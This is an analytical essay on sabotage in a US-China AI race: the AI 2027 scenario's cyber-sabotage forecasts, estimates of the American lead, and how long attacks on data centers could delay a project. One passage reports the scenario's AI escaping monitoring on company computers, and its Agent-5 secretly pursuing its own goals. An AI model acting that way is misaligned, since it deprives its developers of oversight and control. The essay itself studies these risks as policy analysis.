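A threat of sabotage can be entirely believable even if the delay would be short. In the exercises Abecassis describes, sabotage was routine, and both sides carried on. A threat of long delay can also be hard to believe. Delaney estimates that high-altitude nuclear detonations could set American AI back by years, but American officials might assume that China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" were followed by little action. If they were wrong, the detonations could still cause that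 delay.

A leader that expects to lose only a few weeks has little reason to give in, so evidence of short delays weakens MAIM as a deterrent. But evidence that leaders would dismiss the threat does not show how long an attack would delay them.

MAIM works only if the leader believes the threat, because its purpose is to make the leader hold back. A follower that only wants to catch up doesn't need to threaten the leader, and might prefer that the leader suspect nothing. If a leader three months ahead dismisses the danger and then loses four months to an attack, its rival reaches AGI first.

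## The view that sabotage mostly helps the project already ahead

The debate over MAIM is mostly about a follower attacking a leader. In AI 2027, the leading American project's attacks cause the longest delays, because its AI is better at hacking. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. A background paper by one of the co-authors, Romeo Dean, estimates how much each side slows the other, and is still the most explicit numerical treatment of sabotage in an AI race.

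### The sabotage story in AI 2027

The scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research around DeepCent. It also begins work on a huge data center with secure housing for researchers, and later cuts the site off from outside networks. Dean attributes China's early interest in security mainly to fear of American cyberattacks.

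In February 2027, China steals Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, and DeepCent puts it to work. The president retaliates by authorizing cyberattacks on DeepCent, but the attacks do no serious immediate damage because 40% of China's computing power for AI is already at the isolated site. This first exchange favors the follower, since China gains more from the theft than it loses to the sabotage.

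By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. Its progress multiplier is 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25, and AI 2027 attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to a shortage of computing power. Fear of sabotage makes the shortage slightly worse, because China excludes chips at poorly secured sites from the national project.

In October, OpenBrain's safety researchers warn that its newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using it. Those who want to continue argue that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, which would probably require physical strikes. The scenario then splits into two endings.

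In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5. Part of Agent-5's appeal is that it could conduct untraceable cyberattacks on China. DeepCent slips from two months behind to three. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the president turns the offer down. AI 2027 doesn't say how much of the extra month comes from sabotage.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, builds a safer but weaker model, and loses its lead. By December 2027, OpenBrain and DeepCent, the Chinese project, have AIs of similar ability, and their cyber conflict is deadlocked. But American attacks and the threat of them slow DeepCent by about 25%, while OpenBrain slows down less. OpenBrain has also taken over its American competitors' computing power, so it has five times as much as DeepCent, and it slowly pulls ahead again. In February 2028,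 OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, and DeepCent's slowdown has grown to 40%.

Both of those percentages include the slowdown from China's own precautions, such as checking its training data many times. This may be why DeepCent loses a quarter of its speed to an opponent whose AI is no better than its own. If so, much of the slowdown comes from fear of attacks, and a follower that accepted more risk could avoid part of it.

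### The forecast in numbers

Dean's estimates run to December 2027 and follow the race ending. They rest on the hacking horizon, the length of the hacking tasks that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a team of five top professionals would need to complete it.

| Date | US hacking horizon | Chinese hacking horizon | US advantage | Slowdown of the Chinese project | Slowdown of the US project |
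|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 to 1 | 2% | 1% |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 2.4 to 1 | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 4 to 1 | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 50 to 1 | 40% | 5% |

Three months at the December 2027 rates would set China back 1.2 months and the United States 0.15 months, or less than five days, so the American lead would grow by just over one month under the lead formula. Three months at the August rates would set China back nine days and the United States about three, so the lead would grow by only six days.

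Most of the effect therefore comes late in the year. If the percentages rise in a straight line between the dates in the table, sabotage delays China by about 1.4 months over 2027, and one month of that comes after August. It delays the United States by about ten days.

The table gives 3% for Chinese attacks in August 2027, but Dean's worked example uses 10% (a multiplier of 25 instead of 27.78). The table's figure for American attacks on China is 10%, so the example probably uses the wrong country's figure. If Chinese attacks did reduce the American multiplier by 10% in August, the two sides would be harming each other equally, and the leader's advantage would not appear until the last months of the year.

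The hacking horizons depend on the rest of the scenario more than they appear to. The early ones come from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions, the hardest of which took the fastest human team 25 hours. Dean expects American AI to solve all of them by the end of 2026. No benchmark is left to extrapolate from after that, so the later horizons are based on the assumption that hacking ability rises along with the progress multiplier. The table is therefore not evidence that the better researcher will be the better hacker, because it was built on that assumption. The final American figure, 200,000 hours, is about a century of full-time work for the team of five, and nobody has measured human performance on a task of that length.

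Eli Lifland, another co-author, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the aim was to be as plausible as possible at the scenario's level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely to be exactly right. The slowdown percentages are best read as hypotheses of this kind.

### The poll behind the estimates

The only outside evidence for the slowdown percentages is Dean's January 2025 poll on how large a hacking advantage the United States would need to gain an extra month of lead within three months. Respondents were told to assume that Chinese AI had a hacking horizon of one day. Their answer was an American horizon of 23.2 days, an advantage of about 23 to 1. Dean takes this to mean that the required advantage is roughly between 10 to 1 and 50 to 1. American AI reaches 50 to 1 in December 2027.

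The poll lists ten participants and a 90% response rate, which may mean it has only nine answers, since an earlier poll with 30 participants and the same rate has 27. With so few answers, one unusual opinion can change the result. If 23.2 is a simple average of nine answers, one participant switching from 10 to 100 would raise it by ten.

The question also covers only a small part of the table. It concerns only one effect size, a gain of a month in three months, so the answers don't show whether a 4 to 1 advantage would produce a slowdown of 10% or 1%. Nobody asked participants what China would need to slow the United States. Participants compared an AI with a one-day horizon to one with a horizon of about three weeks, whereas the December forecast compares horizons of 4,000 and 200,000 hours. The ratio is similar, but a defender whose AI can do months of expert work might be much harder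 to hurt than one whose AI can do only a day's work.

Treating a gain of one month in three as a 33% slowdown is also slightly too simple, because the question was about the size of the lead, which depends on American speed too. If American research ran 5% slower in the same period, Chinese research would have to slow by about 38% for the lead to grow by a month. That is close to Dean's 40%, so the forecast is at least consistent with the poll.

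A poll like this can show that a handful of security professionals expected that a saboteur would need a very large advantage to delay a rival by even a month. That is useful evidence against the idea that a slightly better AI could shut down a rival, but it is very weak support for any particular percentage.

### Why the better AI might be better at both attack and defense

The general argument doesn't depend on these numbers. In AI 2027, Agent-2 is a little worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once, faster than defenders can respond. By August 2027, according to Dean, OpenBrain's AIs can do hacking work that would take 250 top professionals a working day, while DeepCent's can do the work of only 60. The leader can also use the same skill to defend its own systems. From September, copies of Agent-4 watch OpenBrain's network and constantly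 test it for flaws, which other copies repair.

A simple model shows how being better at finding flaws helps a project both protect its own systems and attack its rival's. Suppose each project's systems contain 100 flaws. The leader's AI can find 90% of the flaws in any system, the follower's AI can find 50%, and each project repairs the flaws it finds in its own systems. The leader has 10 flaws left, and the follower's AI finds 5 of them. The follower has 50 left, and the leader's AI finds 45. The leader's AI is less than twice as good at finding flaws, but the leader ends up with nine times as many flaws to exploit. If the follower's AI could find only flaws that the leader's AI also found, the follower would have none to exploit.

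This fits Dean's forecast. For most of 2027 the Chinese project is better protected against theft than the American one because it runs on a single isolated site, but it still loses more to sabotage. Dean writes that only extreme isolation keeps it going. The leader's advantage could also compound, since a project that loses 40% of its speed falls further behind in AI, which widens the gap in hacking ability.

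Sabotage strongly favors the leader only if AI research is already accelerating very fast, because the hacking advantage a lead gives depends on how fast AI is improving. The American hacking horizon in the table grows 500-fold between August and December 2027, doubling about every two weeks. At that rate, a two-month lead gives an advantage of about 22 to 1, almost exactly what the poll required. But AI 2027 cites measurements by the evaluator METR in which the length of coding tasks that AIs could handle doubled about every four months from 2024. If hacking ability doubled at that rate, even a six-month lead would give an advantage of less than 3 to 1, and reaching 23 to 1 would take a lead of 18 months.

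Theft could also remove the advantage. In a November 2024 poll reported by Dean, 21 of 27 people at a security workshop agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model from an American company before 2030. A follower that steals the leader's newest model gets its hacking ability too, though a leader with more computing power can still run more copies. In the scenario, OpenBrain builds a better model within a month of the theft, so the gap in hacking ability barely changes. A leader that improved more slowly would face an equally skilled opponent for longer.

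A company has the AI, but a government would carry out the attacks. In AI 2027, the Defense Department starts working with OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy slows the work. China, which has brought its AI research under state control, might use a weaker model sooner. A two-month delay in handing the best American model to the government would cancel a two-month lead in hacking.

A more capable AI can give the leader an advantage against China, but the leader may not be able to trust that AI either. Dean estimates that by December 2027, OpenBrain's AI would have an 80% chance of success at taking over enough of the company's computers to run work that nobody monitors, in a way that people could reverse only by shutting the machines down. The figure for DeepCent's less capable AI is 50%. In the race ending, Agent-5 secretly pursues its own goals while it helps the United States pull ahead.

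On the other hand, the leading country may be harder to set back than the scenario suggests. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the group that wrote AI 2027, two American competitors are only a month behind the front-runner. The United States would have to protect three projects, but a Chinese attack that stopped only the front-runner would shorten the American lead by at most a month.

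### Why defense might win later

Dean tentatively expects both sides to approach a point in 2028 when defense has the upper hand. AI 2027 supports this by citing *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a 2019 theory paper, as predicting that better AI will eventually favor cyberdefense.

The model with 100 flaws shows one way this could happen. Suppose both AIs improve, so that the leader's finds 99% of flaws and the follower's finds 95%. The follower repairs the 95 flaws it finds, and the leader's AI finds nearly all of the remaining five. The leader's openings fall from 45 to about five even though its AI has improved, because it can exploit only the flaws that the follower hasn't repaired.

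Real projects keep gaining new flaws as they add software and hardware, and AI-written code may add flaws faster than people ever did. A defender also needs time to make repairs, which could mean interrupting research. The shift to defense is therefore plausible, but its date is a guess. In the slowdown ending, the balance is still moving toward the United States in February 2028, because its lead in AI is growing again.

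If defense eventually wins, the leader benefits from sabotage only for a limited period. In Dean's table, that period begins after August 2027, when the hacking advantage jumps from 4:1 to 50:1. It could end within a year.

### What the leader could do with the time

A leader that gains a month could use it to get further ahead, or it could slow down and use the month for safety work. The October debate in AI 2027 is about slowing down. DeepCent is two months behind, so if OpenBrain stopped completely, it would lose its lead after two months. If sabotage slowed DeepCent by 40% throughout, DeepCent would take 3.3 months to catch up. The participants can therefore doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, even though Dean expects a large slowdown by December. For OpenBrain to stop for six months and still be level at the end, the United States would have to cut DeepCent's speed by two-thirds.

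The extra time could also improve the leader's bargaining position. In the race ending, China offers its largest concessions after falling three months behind. But a rival losing in cyberspace can turn to military action. In August 2027, Chinese hawks already urge action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips, and in the slowdown ending China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. A month gained by sabotage would help the leader little if it provoked an attack on the leader's chip supply, although chips already installed would keep working.

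### How the authors have revised their dates

Even in April 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasts put AGI in 2027 only as the single most likely year, and their median dates were somewhat later. Events at first seemed to move more slowly than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They calculated that at this pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

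Their forecasts then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo and Dean, all forecast that an AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They had learned of a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

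For sabotage, how long the acceleration lasts matters more than when it starts. Suppose the hacking horizon grew at 65% of the rate in Dean's table, doubling every three weeks instead of every two. A two-month lead would then give the leader a hacking advantage of about 8 to 1, well short of the 23 to 1 in the poll. Reaching 23 to 1 would take a lead of about three months.

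## How large the lead is

How much a month's delay matters depends on how far apart the two sides already are. Most forecasters assume that the United States is about six months ahead of China, and tests of publicly released models give similar figures. But those tests exclude models that companies haven't released, and the American lead is not the same as the leading company's lead.

### The leads that forecasters assume

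In AI 2027, China is about six months behind in mid-2026, with roughly 12% of the world's computing power for AI. By August 2027, after the theft of Agent-2, it is two months behind. Wildeford and Delaney also give a figure of six months for 2022 to 2025.

Other estimates start from computing power. In a November 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. He thinks this advantage is worth a lead of one to two years, or between half and all of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

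Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios. In one, the United States stops the smuggling of advanced chips, blocks China from using them in overseas data centers, and curbs distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the other, the United States does none of this, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

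| Source and date | Who is ahead of whom | Milestone | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | OpenBrain over other companies | Best model of late 2025 | 3 to 9 months |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | OpenBrain over DeepCent | Best model of mid-2026 | About 6 months |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | OpenBrain over DeepCent | Best model of August 2027, after the theft | 2 months |
| Wildeford and Delaney, 2025 | United States over China | General AI capability, 2022 to 2025 | About 6 months |
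| Astral Codex Ten, November 2025 | United States over China | Equal computing power for training | 1 to 2 years |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | United States over China | Best models of 2028, with tighter controls | 12 to 24 months |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | United States over China | Best models of 2028, without them | A few months |

All of these are leads in earlier models, or in whatever the best model is on a given date, so a forecaster has to assume that the gap carries over to AGI.

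The two long estimates agree closely. Anthropic cites a study's projection that tighter controls will leave the United States with about 11 times China's computing power. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, an 11-fold advantage gives 12.5 to 25 months, which is almost exactly Anthropic's range. The agreement is weak confirmation, because both estimates assume that computing power largely determines who is ahead.

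If Alexander's conversion is right, a six-month lead is surprisingly short. One would expect it if the United States had two to three times China's computing power, not ten times. Alexander says most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen. Anthropic points to smuggled chips, overseas data centers and distillation, and thinks Chinese companies would fall well behind without them. Anthropic competes with those companies and campaigns for tighter controls, so its estimate of how much the controls would add to the lead deserves some caution.

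### From test scores to months

Evaluators measure a lag by how old the leader's work was when the follower matched it. If a Chinese company releases a model in June that performs as well as an American model from the previous December, the lag is six months.

Deciding whether two models perform equally well takes a common scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

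P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task, and plots each model's score against its release date.

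In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. CAISI put the lag at about eight months, because V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about that much earlier.

The margin of error on V4 Pro's score was 28 points either way. American models had gained about 460 points in those eight months, or 57 a month, so 28 points equals about two weeks of progress. Statistical error is a minor problem compared with the choice of tests and the method of matching.

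Matching a follower's model to an earlier leading model is difficult because companies release models every few weeks or months, and the two rarely have exactly the same score. The blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Matching the follower to the leading model that scored just above it understates the lag, and matching it to the one that scored just below overstates the lag. The third way, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit smooth lines through both sides' scores and compare those.

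Suppose the leader releases a model scoring 100 in January and one scoring 110 in May, and the follower releases one scoring 104 in July. Matching the follower's model to the leader's higher-scoring model gives a lag of two months, and matching it to the lower-scoring one gives six. A straight line between the leader's two scores reaches 104 in mid-to-late February, which gives a lag of 4.4 months.

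The same data can also give different estimates of the lead depending on whether one averages the gap in months or in points. The research group Epoch AI (2026) combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps control of it.) The average gap in score was 8 points, which equals nearly seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI says the best models have been gaining.

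Both figures can be correct if the leader has recently made a jump. A follower that matches the leader's work from just before the jump is a few months behind by date, but the gap in score is much larger than a few months of ordinary progress would produce.

A follower's lag also grows between its releases. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new Kimi model matched American models that were four months old, Moonshot's lag would grow to ten months just before the next release and average seven months over the cycle. China's national lag grows less because several Chinese developers release models at different times, but a figure taken on release day will still understate the average lag.

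### What the 2026 tests found

On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

More recent tests give similar or slightly shorter lags. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June matched the overall capability of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

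The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model, GLM-5.2, separately. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag on hacking at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them.

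| Evaluator | Follower | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese models | Overall | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
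| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

The open-weight figures are relevant because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese. It isn't clear that the gap between open and closed models is closing in general. AISI found that it had narrowed on hacking, but Epoch's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an overall gap slightly larger than the three-month gap of October 2025.

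The greatest disagreement is about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ranked it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a private test of long office projects. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Artificial Analysis also placed K3 ahead of GPT-5.5, then about three months old. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap was out of date. Flanders-China's headline put the gap at a couple of weeks.

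Government tests of hacking gave very different results. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes didn't convert this gap to months.

The blogger thezvi estimates in *On Kimi K3* that K3 lags by at least four months overall, with a median guess of six. This seems more plausible than a lag of a couple of weeks. K3 does best at office work and automation, where it is nearly level, but it is far behind on difficult technical tasks, so it is probably further from automating AI research than its ranking suggests.

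In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party rejected the six-month figure for hacking. Their evidence was that an American developer had found Z.ai's newest model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. But five months is hardly different from six, and it falls within the range that AISI had already measured.

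### What public models leave out

A project can reach a milestone months before it releases anything. The leader can also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. If each side holds its best model back for a while, the true lead is:

true lead = measured lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If the measured lag were six months, and the leader held its models for three months before release while the follower held its own for one, the true lead would be eight months.

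Nobody outside the companies knows how long they hold models back before release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 instead of releasing it generally, so a comparison of generally available models then would have understated the American lead. But Chinese developers hold models back too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic says Chinese companies seem to be moving toward keeping their best models private. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that neither the governments nor the companies have much reason to reveal their progress or their difficulties.

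The secrecy makes it impossible to check which side holds back more, so the correction could lengthen the lead by several months, barely change it or shorten it.

A follower that uses distillation, training its model on the leader's outputs, can quickly match a released model without being able to produce the next one. Its lag then depends partly on what the leader chooses to release. The House Homeland Security Committee's report finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

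The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), published on December 1, divides Chinese capability into two parts. One comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and the other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. Tilmanr and Schaeffer want to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, and the same question arises if sabotage slows them.

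Suppose China is six months behind and half of its progress depends on new American models. An attack that delays the American leader by two months would also delay China by about one month. The lead would then be five months (6 − 2 + 1), rather than the four an attacker might expect. A follower that depended entirely on the leader could not overtake it by sabotage. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on American models, so the one-half here is only an illustration.

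Benchmarks can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, which included some that no developer could have seen, it was eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have chosen them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

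Z.ai similarly claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the model scored significantly lower than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test.

Easy tests also hide differences. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics tests and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, although GPT-5.5 was far ahead on harder tasks. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) summarizes a widely reported finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. That percentage alone does not give the lag in time, because a small difference in score can take many months to close.

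Some estimates may instead overstate the lead. AISI did not tune its setup for open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. JPMorganChase thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is narrower than benchmarks suggest. K3 also did well on a private test, so leaked or hand-picked questions can't explain all of its success.

### The range the evidence supports

The evidence on publicly released models supports an American lead over China of about four to nine months in overall capability, and six months is a reasonable middle figure. For hacking, a lead of four to seven months is better supported. CNAS gives a wider range of three to twelve months, according to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese translation of the CNAS report on the security risks of China's AI.

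The upper end of the range reflects events in November 2026. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that new American limits on the use of overseas data centers and OpenAI's and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation were delaying Chinese releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

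Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. If the same amount of work took twice as long, that would be a 50% slowdown, more than the 40% peak slowdown that Dean forecast from American sabotage of China. A government that wants a longer lead may therefore gain more from controlling chips than from hacking, with less risk of retaliation.

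A lead of six months is therefore a fair assumption for a race that began today. By 2028, the lead could shrink to the two months in AI 2027, but only if something changed, such as a major theft. It could also grow to Anthropic's 12 to 24 months, but only if the new controls worked very well.

### The company's lead and the country's lead

The gap between the best American companies is much smaller than six months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both came out in April 2026, and AISI counted them together among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. When CAISI compared them, Mythos Preview was well ahead at developing exploits, GPT-5.5 scored higher on a set of hacking puzzles, and the two were almost level on the private programming test.

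On that evidence, the second American company is probably level with the first or up to a few months behind. AI 2027's figure of three to nine months looks too high for the nearest competitor. Here too, unreleased models could change the estimate.

A country's lead depends on whichever of its projects arrives first:

national lead = foreign rival's arrival − earliest arrival of any domestic project

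Suppose two American projects are on course to reach AGI in month 0 and month 2, and a Chinese project in month 7. The first project leads its nearest competitor by two months, but the United States leads China by seven.

| Delay to the first US project | Delay to the second | Earliest US arrival | US lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Month 0 | 7 months |
| 1 month | None | Month 1 | 6 months |
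| 2 months | None | Month 2 | 5 months |
| 12 months | None | Month 2 | 5 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | Month 6 | 1 month |
| 8 months | 6 months | Month 8 | China leads by 1 month |

Even a year-long outage at the first project would leave the United States five months ahead. To arrive first, China would have to delay the first project by more than seven months and the second by more than five. If each successful attack delayed one project by two months, China would need four successful attacks on the first and three on the second. It would also have to delay a third American project, due in month 3, by more than four months.

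The second project protects the national lead only when the delay to the first is longer than the gap between the two companies. A two-month delay is shorter than that gap, so it cuts the lead from seven months to five whether or not the attacker also delays the second project. An attacker could remove this protection by delaying both companies at once, for example by disrupting a supplier they share.

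The attacker also has to know which project is in front. If it stopped the second project for a year, mistaking it for the first, the American lead would still be seven months. That mistake would be easy to make, because the companies are so close together and keep their best models hidden.

Merging the American projects would remove the backup. Suppose a merger brought AGI forward by one month, extending the American lead over China from seven months to eight. A six-month outage at the merged project would cut the lead to two months. If the projects stayed separate, the same outage at the first would leave a lead of five months, because the second would still be that far ahead of China. In this example the merger is worthwhile only if the United States expects outages of less than three months.

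An American attacker would face the same problem in China. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each released a leading Chinese model between April and July 2026, so stopping any one of them would widen the American lead by no more than that company's lead over the next Chinese company. A merged national project, like DeepCent in AI 2027, would leave China with little backup.

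## How long a cyberattack could delay a leading project

The best-known estimate is that one attack could disable an AI data center for six months to a year. It comes from an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. The estimate probably doesn't refer to a cyberattack, and losing a data center for six months would set a project back six months only if all its work depended on that site.

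### Where the six-month figure comes from

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) describe visiting a large AI data center with former special forces operators. One special forces operator judged that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of such a site. When they asked the data center's security lead how long it would take to get the facility back online, the security lead answered, "A year? Six months at least." They put the facility's cost at $2 billion.

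Outsiders can't check the estimate because the public version redacts the component, the method and most of the security lead's explanation. The estimate concerns a strike that destroys equipment, and it appears under physical security, which Harris and Harris treat separately from cybersecurity. The duration and the cost came from different people. Harris and Harris cite no past repair that took this long.

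They do give a good reason to expect slow repairs. Many critical components are on back order for years, and some come mostly or entirely from China, which might delay shipments to a rival. But they also report that simple, cheap additions to a site could block the least expensive versions of the attack, and that special government authority could considerably shorten the wait for parts. A government that considered the project vital would presumably use that authority.

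The Harris brothers also told TIME about an attack on a specific component of a similar data center. If it had worked, the attack would have knocked the site offline for months. Perrigo's article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, doesn't say where or when this happened. If the story is accurate, somebody thought such an attack was worth trying, but the months of downtime are a prediction because the attack failed.

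A cyberattack could cause an outage this long if it ruined equipment that takes months to replace. Harris and Harris think a computer attack could damage data center hardware, but they don't estimate the repair time. If an attack affects only software, the site can run again once engineers have removed the intruder and restored its systems.

### What other estimates exist

No one seems to have published an estimate, based on tests or past incidents, of how long one cyberattack would delay a frontier AI project. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says "we have no idea" how practical it is for countries to sabotage each other's AI projects. Its model covers only the physical destruction of computing power. Dean's table and poll cover cyber sabotage, but they estimate the effect of a sustained campaign.

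Attacks on other large facilities give a rough idea of how long an outage can last. Iranian hackers reportedly broke into a British power plant in July 2026 and caused it to shut down for four days, according to the Center for AI Safety.

In the same month, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop exercise with members of two congressional committees. In the exercise, described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent trained on more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing in a crisis over Taiwan. The agent's first simulated attacks disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days, while railways and airports kept working.

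The power plant attack is better evidence than the exercise because it really happened, while the exercise probably reflects what its designers assumed about ports. Neither involved a data center, and the power plant hackers may not have been trying to keep it closed for longer. Still, given these examples, an outage of days is at least as natural a starting point as Gladstone's six months.

### From a closed site to a late project

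Suppose a project has four equal sites, and an attack closes one of them for six months. The project keeps 75% of its computing power. If we assume, for illustration, that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, the project runs at √0.75, or about 87%, of its normal speed. Over six months, this 13% slowdown delays the project by about three and a half weeks.

The square root represents diminishing returns. A project that doubles its computing power does research only 1.4 times as fast, because its researchers were already running their most useful experiments. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* also assumes diminishing returns, and points out that losses therefore slow research more the less computing power the project has left. If research speed were instead proportional to computing power, losing one site in four would delay the project by 1.5 months.

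| Sites closed for six months | Delay if speed grows with the square root of computing power | Delay if speed is proportional to computing power |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten | 0.3 months | 0.6 months |
| One of four | 0.8 months | 1.5 months |
| One of two | 1.8 months | 3 months |
| The only one | 6 months | 6 months |

The delay could be shorter still if the developer took computing power away from its customers. The LessWrong model assumes that the leading company spends 37% of its frontier computing power on serving customers. Such a company could lose a quarter of its total and keep its research at full speed, though it would lose revenue and perhaps annoy its customers.

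The number of sites affected can matter more than the length of the outage. Stopping all four sites for three and a half weeks would delay the project as much as stopping one site for six months. Even a project with many sites could lose several at once if they share software or suppliers.

The four-site calculation also treats the sites as interchangeable. If the closed site was doing the main training run and no other site could take it over, all work that needed the new model would have to wait, and the delay could approach the full six months. If engineers could restart the run elsewhere after a month, the delay would be closer to one month, plus whatever time the project lost by running on fewer chips.

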